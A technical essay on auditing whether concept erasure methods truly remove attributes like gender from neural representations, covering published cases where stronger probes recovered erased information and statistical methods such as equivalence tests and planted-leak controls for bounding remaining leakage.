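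What an attacker can learn from the vectors also depends on what the attacker already knows. If the vectors predict gender only because they reveal occupation, an attacker who already knows the occupation learns nothing new from them. The auditor can measure what the vectors add by comparing a probe that receives the vector and the occupation with one that receives only the occupation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a conditional form of V-information for such comparisons. The probe without the vector must also be strong, since a weak one would make the vectors seem to reveal more than they do. Similarly, for tests of whether a language model saw certain texts in training, Braun requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the texts.

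Hewitt and Liang's concern matters more when researchers erase a concept to find out whether a network needs it. The relevant predictors are the functions that the network's remaining layers can compute. A very large MLP might detect a trace of gender that those layers could not use, so its success would not show that the experiment had failed. But linear probes would be too weak a test, because the remaining layers are nonlinear.

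## Erasures that a stronger or different probe overturned

Several published erasures looked complete until someone tried another probe. The first probe had failed for one of four reasons: it belonged to a family that could not express the remaining pattern, its training had not found the pattern, it read the wrong part of the network, or it was not given information that an attacker might have. An auditor needs to know which reason applies because a remedy for one may not fix the others; for example, training a linear probe with ten more random seeds will not help it separate a cluster from a ring around it.

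### The adversary at 49%

In an early case, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used adversarial training, then a common way to hide attributes. A recurrent encoder turned each tweet into a vector. One small MLP used the vector for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet's emoji had been positive or negative. A second MLP, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Each training step updated the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse.

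After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race correctly for 49.0% of the development tweets, which is about chance because the tweets were split evenly between two groups. The race labels were estimated from the tweet authors' locations and words. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new MLP, which they called the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets, but it predicted race correctly for 56.0% of the development tweets. With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

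An attacker had scored 64.5% on the development tweets when the model was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed some of the information about race. In three other combinations of task and attribute, attackers scored between 57.3% and 63.1% although the adversaries had ended near 50%.

The adversary's architecture cannot have been the problem, because the attacker had the same one. A more likely cause is that the adversary had to learn from vectors that kept changing, since the encoder was updated after every step to make the current adversary less accurate. The attacker could train on fixed vectors for as long as it needed. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had removed the information only from its own training tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers still scored between 58.1% and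 64.3%, so the adversary had missed information even in the data it trained on.

Rare words may account for part of the leak. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten seeds and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. Words found only in those tweets were significantly rarer than words found only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The rare words may have appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to neutralise them.

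Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave it up to five times as much weight in training, and used several adversaries at once. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary did better than the original. Five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries the network could not learn its main task. In a version of the data where sentiment and race were associated, larger adversaries made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

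The improvement to 54.8% is also smaller than it looks, because 54.8% is the lowest of 13 scores for that task. Picking the lowest score understates a leak, the opposite of the bias from picking the highest. If all 13 encoders had leaked equally and the errors were independent, the lowest score would have been about 0.8 points too low on average. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an adversary's score during training cannot be trusted, and that researchers should train a separate attacker, preferably on unseen data.

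### Protection against one kernel

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure with kernels and found that their eraser worked against the probe it was designed for and almost no other. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors and corresponds to a list of features computable from each vector. For a single number x, for example, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 uses the features 1, x and x². A support vector machine with a given kernel is a linear classifier on that kernel's features.

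The eraser found a direction in this feature space that revealed gender and removed it. A neural network then learned to produce ordinary vectors whose features matched the edited ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe word vectors for words that lean male or female. Before erasure, probes with every kernel told the two groups apart with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy after erasure.

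| Eraser's kernel | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe with fixed, different settings | MLP with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all five | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Even a polynomial probe could recover a concept that was erased using a polynomial kernel, if the probe's kernel had different settings. Suppose each man's representation is −1 or 1, with equal probability. Three quarters of the women have the value 0, and one eighth each have −2 and 2. Both groups have an average of 0 for x and 1 for x², so no linear classifier on the degree-2 features can beat a constant under a convex loss. But a probe with a kernel of degree 4 can compute x⁴ − 4x², which is −3 for every man and 0 for every woman.

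In the full results, a probe with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every one of these erasures, including those after which an MLP still scored 97%. Probes of the same kind had scored above 99% on the original vectors. High accuracy before erasure is therefore little evidence that a probe can detect what remains afterwards, which may take a quite different form.

Akbari and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure. Removing a concept linearly in a kernel's feature space protects against linear classifiers in that space, but it would guarantee full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian, because a Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances.

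### Neural probes at chance, a support vector machine at 80%

Tests of newer erasers, which aim for full independence, have exposed a different weakness in probes. Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, alternates between training a network to reduce the dependence between the vectors and the concept, and selecting features of the network's output that are uncorrelated with the concept but still useful. To test whether the alternation was necessary, they tried a single network with four hidden layers, without the selection step, on BERT vectors of the biographies.

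After this eraser was applied, Akbari and colleagues' MLP probes scored at chance, while a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel scored around 80%. An audit using only MLPs would have reported that gender was gone. But when Akbari and colleagues used the feature-selection step to reduce the number of dimensions and retrained the MLPs, they did about as well as the support vector machine. Processing a vector cannot add information about gender, so the information must have been there when the MLPs first failed.

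Akbari and colleagues attribute the first failure to difficulty in training. This is plausible, because an MLP can get stuck on a poor solution, while training a support vector machine is a convex problem and avoids this. However, the feature-selection step also applies nonlinear functions, so together with the MLP it forms a richer classifier than the MLP alone. The experiment therefore doesn't fully distinguish a training failure from a function class that was too small. In either case, an auditor who had only trained more seeds of the same MLP might have missed the leak.

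### Can ten probes support a claim of full erasure?

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the complete version of Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure, based on the highest accuracy from their ten probes. The maximum is the right summary for a claim that a concept is absent, but the probes come from only two families, an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units and support vector machines with Gaussian kernels.

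The MLP's three seeds protect against an unlucky start, but not against a learning rate, width or level of regularisation that suits the erased vectors badly. The seven support vector machines are more varied, with a width parameter γ from 0.5 to 10. In a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two vectors at distance r is exp(−γr²). At a distance of 1, this is 0.61 for γ = 0.5 and 0.00005 for γ = 10, so the pool includes both smooth boundaries and very local ones. But Obliviator also uses Gaussian kernels to measure dependence during erasure. The 2022 results are a reason to include other families of probe too, since an eraser may most easily defeat probes that resemble its own test.

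Akbari and colleagues also use the ten probes to decide when to stop the erasure. They continue until the highest probe accuracy is close to the share of the most common label, so these probes are necessarily near chance when the process ends. An independent test needs probes that had no influence on the stopping point.

They tried two other kinds of probe on the BERT biographies: an MLP with five hidden layers, run three times, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, with three maximum depths. Both recovered less gender information than the original pool. This is some evidence that the pool is not easily beaten, but it would be better evidence if the extra probes had been stronger, because a weak probe can miss information that a strong one would recover.

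As the erasure proceeded, the five-layer MLP's accuracy on its own training data also fell to near chance. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors of men and women now overlap, but they acknowledge that finitely many points in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to overlap so closely that no classifier can fit them. Their own ablation also gives reason for doubt, because MLPs had been at chance on vectors from which another probe could predict gender with 80% accuracy. The low training accuracy may therefore mean that the groups overlap, or only that the MLP is hard to train.

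The theory does not guarantee complete erasure either. With a rich enough kernel, such as a Gaussian, the dependence measure is zero only under independence. But to save computation, Akbari and colleagues approximate the kernel with 1,500 to 6,000 random features. Two different distributions can have the same averages on any finite list of features, as the men and women in the earlier example did on x and x². Training also minimises an estimate from a finite sample, and that estimate may be small even when the true dependence is not zero.

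The ten probes therefore support only the narrower claim that neither this MLP nor these Gaussian support vector machines could predict gender much better than chance. This is still a harder test than most erasers have been given. Claiming full erasure would require testing probes from more families, tuning them on the erased vectors, and stating a margin instead of "close to" chance.

### How other recent erasers were tested

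Saillenfest and Lemberger tested their nonlinear eraser, LEOPARD, with scikit-learn MLPs and reported the average accuracy of five runs. LEOPARD projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen to match the groups' distributions as closely as possible. They compared it with two older nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM. The table shows their results for gender on the BERT biographies, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

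| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Description length, in kilobits | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD after linear erasure, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD after linear erasure, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |

Description length measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels, and a higher value suggests better erasure. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions did best by accuracy, followed by KRaM and then FaRM. By description length, FaRM did best of the three, followed by KRaM and then LEOPARD.

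Reporting the highest of the five runs instead of their average would probably have raised these erasers' accuracies by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is how much they varied between runs. Using a single family of probes is a more serious limitation. In Akbari and colleagues' comparison, which also used frozen BERT vectors of the biographies and no occupation labels, every rival eraser, including FaRM and KRaM, remained at least 8 points from chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger had put KRaM only 2.9 points above chance. The two groups trained the erasers separately, so their versions may have differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if the MLPs had missed part of the leak. Akbari and colleagues did not test LEOPARD.

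Simai and colleagues support their claims of erasure with nonlinear probes and with statistical tests of dependence on held-out data. These tests complement probes because they check for any relationship between the vectors and the concept without training a classifier. Their theorem gives less support on the biographies because it assumes that everything in the vector apart from gender is independent of gender, and in this dataset occupation is associated with gender. They acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and found in a simulation that small departures from it caused only small losses.

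### Deleting the direction that a probe found

A probe can also fail because an edit targeted that probe. Interpretability researchers often train a linear probe, delete the direction given by its weights, and check whether the network still performs its task. If it does, they may conclude that the network did not need the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the deletion removes the concept at all.

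Jiang trained small networks of several types on formal tasks. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even (the parity). Another was to track how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang fitted a linear probe to a layer, deleted the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, accuracy after the deletion was within 0.02 of accuracy before it. For nesting depth in the first layer of a transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For parity in the last layer of Mamba, a recurrent type of network, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

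The original probe could not have detected this. If w is its weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited representation is h′ = h − (h·w)w. The probe's score is then h′·w = h·w − h·w = 0 for every input, so a binary probe gives the same answer every time, however much information the layer still contains.

Jiang's explanation uses a layer that stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first number, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second. Deleting one direction would be enough if it were (1, 1), the direction of the difference between the two groups' means, because that would remove both copies. For a binary concept, one direction is always enough to equalise the means, which is why LEACE needs only one, but a probe's weights need not point along it.

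Deleting more probe directions lowers the accuracy of a new probe only slowly. Jiang also used INLP, which refits the probe after each deletion, deleting up to 100 directions from layers of 128 dimensions. For parity in one type of recurrent network, a new probe still averaged 85.9% accuracy after 100 deletions, compared with 50% for chance. In larger pretrained networks with 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions. Refitting a probe after an edit takes little computation, and Jiang recommends doing it before interpreting any change in the network's behaviour.

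### Later layers and other words

Erasing a concept inside a running network raises a further problem, because later layers continue to process the edited vectors. This matters less when an organisation only publishes the edited vectors. The biographies in the LEOPARD and Obliviator studies fit this second case, as each text is represented by one vector.

In a transformer, each layer combines information from the vectors of different words. Suppose an eraser removes gender from the vector of a biography's last word at layer 16 but leaves the other words alone. The vector for "her" still contains gender, and layer 17 can copy it back into the last word's vector. A probe on that vector could then find gender at layer 17, even though it would find none at layer 16.

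Editing every word's vector closes this route but may leave others. After a linear erasure, the next layer can turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one. Later layers may also be able to recover gender even after it has been completely erased from each vector separately. For example, one word's vector might contain a random bit, 0 or 1, while another's contains the same bit for women and the opposite bit for men. Each vector alone is independent of gender, but comparing the two reveals it with certainty. To ensure that later layers cannot recover gender, all the vectors they can read must be jointly independent of it.

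One of Jiang's runs comes close to demonstrating recovery after the edited layer. Jiang deleted 23 directions in the last layer of a Mamba network trained on parity. A new linear probe then scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Since its output depended on parity, the steps after the edit must have used information the probe missed. Jiang refitted probes at the edited layer but not at later ones. This also happened with only one seed, so the run does not show how common such recovery is.

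The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong layer to edit. In Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers, Jiang's probe for nesting depth reached its highest accuracy, 98.8%, in the last layer. Deleting the probe's direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it lowered the network's accuracy by 30 percentage points. In a pretrained Mamba network, the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at the probe's best layer and by 46 points four layers earlier. These drops varied between seeds, with standard deviations of about 20 points at the most sensitive layers, but in every pretrained network tested, the layer where the probe was most accurate was not the layer where deletion had the largest effect.

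Some location errors come from software. Jiang found that the Mamba code returns a layer's output in two parts, whose sum is passed to the next layer. An auditor who stores only one part misses this addition. The stored vector then differs from the correct one by about 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, the standard option for saving every layer's vectors returns the last layer's vector after an extra normalisation step. If the eraser edits one vector and the probe reads another, the probe's score is not reliable evidence about the edit.

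### Hidden overall, readable within a diagnosis

In the remaining case, the auditor uses the probe to test for the wrong thing. In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, a hospital wants to share vectors so that others can detect a collapsed lung without learning whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. The two are strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images that show a tube and 11% of those that don't.

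He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and the result passed two common audits. A linear probe trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the algebra requires. The second audit compared the best attack on new patients with what the diagnosis alone reveals. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can rank patients with a collapsed lung above the others, which gives an AUROC for tubes of

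½ + ½(0.881 − 0.109) = 0.886

If the vectors revealed nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis, no attack could exceed this value. The best attack reached 0.804, so the vectors seemed to add nothing.

But an attack can stay below 0.886 and still use more than the diagnosis. When He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 they had set as the level noise might reach. The vectors therefore revealed past treatment among patients with the same diagnosis, although both other audits had passed.

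Equalising the overall averages can create a difference within each diagnosis. Suppose a score for collapsed lung averages 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for those without it. It then averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. A linear eraser has to make these two averages equal. If it keeps the full difference between the diagnoses, it must lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to tell whether a patient has a tube.

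In the actual data, this effect accounted for only part of the leak. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same vectors they released, which removes the error from applying it to new patients. A logistic regression given the diagnosis then had an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. On new patients, logistic regression alone reached 0.606, while the main attack, which could use MLPs, reached 0.771. Much of the leak was therefore nonlinear, and finding it would have required an MLP even with the right comparison group.

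He and colleagues also tested a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. The AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis was almost unchanged, at 0.767, but the AUROC over all patients was 0.857, compared with 0.804 for ordinary LEACE. An audit based on the overall AUROC would have rated the new version as leakier, mainly because it preserves the permitted link between tubes and diagnosis. Another defence, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, increased leakage, raising an MLP's AUROC within diagnoses by between 0.066 and 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors.

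The choice of comparison group matters much less when the attribute and the task are weakly associated. On 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, the AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900 within task groups and differed from the overall AUROC by only about 0.003 on average. An overall audit with MLPs would have found nearly all of those leaks. The evidence for a large difference comes from one pair of attributes in one hospital's data, which included only 170 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

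### Working out why a probe failed

An auditor can separate the causes by changing one part of the audit at a time. The table gives a comparison for each cause.

| Cause of the failure | What to change | Effect in a published case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function class | The family of probe | From 59% with the eraser's own polynomial kernel to 97% with an MLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) |
| Failed optimisation | The training, with the same architecture and data | From 49.0% during adversarial training to 56.0% on fixed vectors (Elazar and Goldberg) |
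| Wrong location | The direction, layer or word that the probe reads | From a constant answer to 98.8% after refitting on the same layer (Jiang) |
| Wrong conditioning variable | What the probe knows besides the vector | From an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.564 in one diagnosis group, with logistic regression both times (He and colleagues) |

The first two causes are the hardest to tell apart. When a support vector machine predicts gender from the erased vectors and an MLP fails to, the auditor can train the same MLP to imitate the support vector machine's scores on those vectors. If the imitation also predicts gender well for new people, the MLP could express the pattern and its original training had failed. If the imitation fails, the cause remains unknown, because the second training may also have failed.

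Each of these leaks was found with a probe that worked, and that probe then helped to identify the cause. When every probe fails, the auditor has no such comparison and can't tell whether the failures come from a complete erasure or from any of the four causes.

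## How to bound the concept information that remains

When every probe fails, an auditor can often show that any remaining leak is small, but not that the concept is completely gone. A bound that covers only the probes the auditor trained requires a few thousand fresh examples and no assumptions about the vectors, but one that covers every possible classifier requires either strong assumptions or an eraser built for the purpose.

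### Why a failed test is not evidence of absence

Suppose a probe labels 212 of the 400 balanced biographies correctly, or 53%. A test at the 5% level requires at least 217 correct labels, so the score isn't significantly above chance. But a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would also miss that threshold about 36% of the time, and 53% is closer to 55% than to 50%. According to Hemerik, researchers who don't reject a null hypothesis make no claim.

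If failed tests counted as successful erasures, weaker audits would also produce more successes. With only 40 biographies, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would fail the test about two thirds of the time.

In *Replication of "null results"*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in a project that repeated cancer biology experiments. For 15 effects that the original researchers had reported as absent, the project counted a replication as successful if neither study found a significant effect. By this standard, 11 of the 15 succeeded. Pawel and colleagues instead checked whether both studies could rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit. Only 4 of the 15 pairs could, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

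### The equivalence test for one probe

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the leak is too large and needs evidence to conclude otherwise:

1. Before scoring the probe, choose an equivalence margin δ, the largest advantage over chance that counts as negligible.
2. Score the probe on n fresh, balanced examples to get its observed accuracy θ̂.
3. Compute the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, U = θ̂ + 1.645 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n).
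4. Conclude that the leak is within the margin only if U is below 0.5 + δ.

If the true accuracy is 0.5 + δ or higher, U can be below 0.5 + δ only when it is also below the true accuracy, which happens in about 5% of audits. The auditor therefore wrongly clears a leaky eraser at most about 5% of the time.

For an observed accuracy of 53% on 400 biographies, U is about 57.1%, so the auditor can rule out a true accuracy of 58% but not 55%. With a margin of 5 points, 203 or fewer correct answers support the absence claim, 217 or more support the presence claim, and anything in between supports neither. With more data, an auditor can establish both that a leak exists and that it is small. For example, a score of 51% on 40,000 biographies is significantly above chance, but the upper bound on the true accuracy is only 51.4%.

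Equivalence tests come from drug regulation, where a generic drug must deliver neither much more nor much less of its active ingredient than the original. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes the usual method, which runs one test against each limit and requires both to succeed. An auditor should check both limits too, because a classifier that is right 30% of the time reveals as much as one that is right 70% of the time. A test of only the upper limit would also pass the linear probe that scored 11% because the eraser had used the test labels.

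Pawel and colleagues also describe a Bayesian alternative, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit "no leak" than a chosen range of leaks. The result depends heavily on that range. For the probe that scored 53%, a normal prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points gives a Bayes factor of about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. Increasing the standard deviation to 25 points raises the factor to about 4.9, which many researchers would call substantial evidence of no leak. The factor rises mainly because the wider prior includes very large leaks, which fit the data poorly.

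### Choosing and reporting the margin

The right margin depends on how much harm a leak could do. A recruiter's invitations can themselves serve as a probe, so an organisation that can tolerate a 4-point gap between its invitation rates for men and women should choose a margin of 2 points. The 4-point limit holds only if the bound covers every classifier the recruiter might use.

A small average leak can still expose a few people completely. If a classifier knows the gender of 4% of people for certain and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is 52%, which is within a limit of 2 points above chance. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that draft European guidelines on anonymisation require the risk of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual, whereas most tests aggregate over many records.

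Published claims of equivalence often omit the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performed as well as the original. None had a numerical margin declared in advance, and five came with too little information for a reader to assess them numerically.

The same problem makes results from recent erasers hard to judge. Simai and colleagues tested their erased biographies with three more families of probe, which predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of probe. If their test set was as large as the original, which had 99,335 biographies, the most accurate probe's true accuracy would be about 2.8 to 3.4 points above the baseline, so the eraser would pass if the allowed margin were 5 points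 but fail if it were 2.

An auditor who chose a margin after seeing the scores could pass almost any eraser. Auditors who didn't choose one in advance can report the upper bound, which is the tightest margin their data support, and let readers compare it with their own margins. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) recommend reporting the confidence interval beside the margin even when the margin was fixed in advance.

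### A bound for the strongest of many probes

With 1,280 probes, the auditor needs an upper bound on the true accuracy of the strongest one, max θₖ. The auditor can compute an ordinary 95% upper bound Uₖ for each probe and take the largest, without correcting for the number of probes.

To see why, let s be the strongest probe. The auditor doesn't know which probe this is, but training has already settled it, and the scoring data can't change it. Its own bound Uₛ is at least θₛ in 95% of audits. The largest of all the bounds is at least Uₛ, so in at least 95% of audits

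max Uₖ ≥ Uₛ ≥ θₛ = max θₖ

The argument doesn't require independent scores, so the probes can be similar. It applies the intersection-union principle, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to Berger's 1982 work. The null hypothesis is a union, because it is true if any one probe exceeds the margin. The auditor tests each probe at the 5% level and claims absence only if every probe passes. *Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) states the same rule for p-values: the largest of the separate p-values is valid for the whole set.

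A presence claim needs a correction because one lucky score among 1,280 is enough to support it. An absence claim doesn't, because it requires every probe to pass, so one lucky low score isn't enough to support it.

The largest bound is often far above the truth. If all 1,280 probes guess independently, the expected best score on 400 biographies is 58.3%, and its upper bound is about 62.3%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 52.6% and 56.7%. But no general rule can shrink the bound, because when one probe is far ahead of the rest, the largest bound is almost always that probe's own, which is already too low in about 5% of audits.

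### What can invalidate the bound

The proof requires the auditor to fix the list of probes before scoring. Adding more probes later can't lower the bound for the original ones, but the claim doesn't extend to the new ones without fresh data. An auditor who chose them after seeing the scores could favour probes that happen to do badly on those 400 biographies.

The auditor must also keep every probe on the list, including any that exceed the margin. Suppose 20 seeds of an MLP each have a true accuracy of 55%, and the auditor reports only the lowest score, dismissing the others as unstable training. If the scores are independent, at least one seed will pass a test with a 5-point margin in about 63% of audits. The auditor also can't use held-out selection to pick one probe and bound only that probe's accuracy, because a stronger probe may have scored lower during selection.

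As with any held-out score, the scoring biographies must not be used to fit the eraser, decide when to stop erasing, or train or tune the probes. The standard error must be computed with biographies grouped by person.

The bound applies only to the probes with their weights as trained, not to the training procedure, which might produce a stronger probe with another seed or training set. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) proves that any test that only runs a training algorithm and observes the results has limited power to judge the algorithm itself. This limit remains even if we assume the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to its data have little effect.

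An auditor can at least bound the share of seeds that produce a probe exceeding the margin. If that share were 5% or more, probes trained from 59 random seeds would all stay within the margin less than 5% of the time. If all 59 do, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 20 seeds exceed the margin, provided the scoring set is large enough to measure each probe accurately. An attacker could still find one of those rare seeds by trying hundreds and keeping the best.

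### How many examples an absence claim needs

More probes don't increase the risk of a false absence claim, but they make a true one harder to establish. The number of examples that one guessing probe needs to pass with a given probability is

n ≈ (1.645 + z)² / (4δ²)

where z is 0.84 for a probability of 80%. With a 2-point margin, n is about 3,900. If 100 independent probes must all pass with 80% probability, each must pass with a probability of 0.8^(1/100), or 99.8%. This raises z to 2.84 and n to about 12,600. About 12,800 examples are enough whatever the correlations between the scores.

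The table gives the number of scoring examples needed for an 80% chance that every probe passes, if all of them are guessing.

| Probes | 5-point margin, independent scores | 2-point margin, independent scores | 2-point margin, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 32 | 1,700 | 10,500 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 12,600 | 6,600 |
| 1,280 | 2,700 | 17,000 | 7,600 |

The 400 biographies in the running example are too few even for one probe and a 5-point margin. Going from 100 probes to 1,280 increases the number of examples needed by only about a third, whereas halving the margin quadruples it. An auditor who lacks statistical power should therefore collect more data before removing probes. The original *Bias in Bios* test set is large enough for a 1-point margin with all 1,280 probes, which requires about 68,000 examples.

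These figures assume a perfect eraser. If a probe has a true advantage of 1 point and the margin is 2, the test has to detect a difference of only 1 point, which takes about 15,500 examples even for a single probe. The number of examples needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin, as Singh also points out for compressed models.

Fewer examples can be enough when the auditor compares two probes on the same people, for instance to measure what a vector reveals about gender beyond a person's occupation. Singh's formula depends on how often only one of the probes is right, because people on whom both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If only one is right for 12% of people and the two probes are in truth equally accurate, about 1,855 examples give an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within 2 percentage points of each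 other.

For a claim about a training method, the number of training runs can matter more than the number of test examples, because a larger test set reduces the noise in each run's score but not the differences between runs. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two methods whose average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the test had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. Reaching an 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were truly equal.

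### Detection limits and planted leaks

An audit's detection limit is the smallest leak that it would find with a stated probability. On 400 biographies, a test of one probe chosen in advance has an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of about 56.2%. If the auditor applies Bonferroni's correction to 1,280 probes, the strongest probe needs a true accuracy of about 61.9% for the same chance of detection.

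This calculation assumes that training has produced a probe that can read the leak. With too little training data, it may not. Suppose the erased vectors have d independent coordinates with equal variance, and women and men differ by Δ standard deviations along one direction. The best possible accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A simple linear probe that uses the difference between the group means in n balanced training examples has an expected accuracy of about

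Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)))

The term 4d/n comes from errors in the estimated means. With 768 coordinates and a leak that would allow 60% accuracy, the probe reaches only 53.5% after training on 1,600 biographies. It reaches 57.9% with 20,000 and 59.8% with the 258,000 in the *Bias in Bios* training set. An auditor with 1,600 training biographies and plenty of scoring data could correctly conclude that this probe's accuracy is below 55%, while an attacker with more labelled examples could reach almost 60%.

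To measure the detection limit of the whole search, the auditor can plant leaks of known size:

1. Give each person a made-up label at random, so that the vectors contain no information about it.
2. Shift the vectors of everyone with the label by a fixed amount in a random direction.
3. Run the entire search for the made-up label, with the same probes, tuning and amount of data as in the real audit.
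4. Repeat this with new labels and directions, and record how often the search detects the leak.
5. Vary the size of the shift to find the smallest one that the search detects with the stated probability.

The auditor should also plant nonlinear leaks, for example by doubling the spread of one normally distributed coordinate for people with the label. The two groups still have equal means, so ordinary linear probes will usually miss the leak, but the best possible classifier is right 66% of the time. If the MLPs miss it too, their failure to find gender is weak evidence that gender is gone.

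Finding a planted leak shows only that the search can find leaks of that kind. A real eraser may leave a more complicated pattern that is just as easy to exploit once an attacker knows what to look for.

### Was the probe able to find anything?

Several studies from 2026 use such positive controls to interpret their negative results. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007. An equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. The standard error would have been about 0.4 points if the answers had varied as much as an ordinary probe's scores, so the models must have given nearly the same answers with and without an alteration.

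Ferrara ran two controls. A model fine-tuned to report alterations reached an AUROC of about 1.0, so the method could detect a report when there was one. Linear probes detected the alterations from two models' activations with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, so the activations contained the information. Both controls used very strong signals, so the evidence against a faint ability comes from the equivalence test. The bound also applies only to the yes-or-no answers. In one model that always gave the same answer, the stated confidence distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, an auditor who bounds the information available to one kind of probe can miss a leak that another kind would detect.

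Other controls show that a method is quite insensitive. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added artificial signals of increasing strength to data in which it had found no reliable effect. The method detected them reliably only when they were about 7.7 times as strong as the signal measured in the real data. The paper makes no claim about weaker signals or signals of a different form.

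*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of its unchosen options would have led further. The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, with a p-value of 0.18. Sion did not conclude that the information was absent, even though the positive controls had passed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) has a similar rule for experiments that alter a model's activations, in which a negative result means only that the effect is "not established". An upper bound on the probe's accuracy would make Sion's result more useful. The p-value implies a bound of about 55.9% if the test was one-sided and 54.7% if it was two-sided, which would rule out a large effect for this probe but not a small one.

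A control also has to match the conclusion. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which includes a search for emotional responses in physiological recordings, ran its controls separately for each person because its conclusion was about individuals. In an erasure audit, planting a leak at layer 5 would be a poor test of whether the search works at layer 30. The paper also recommends calculating sensitivity from the covariance of the actual measurements, because a textbook effect size can give a sample size wrong by a factor of ten.

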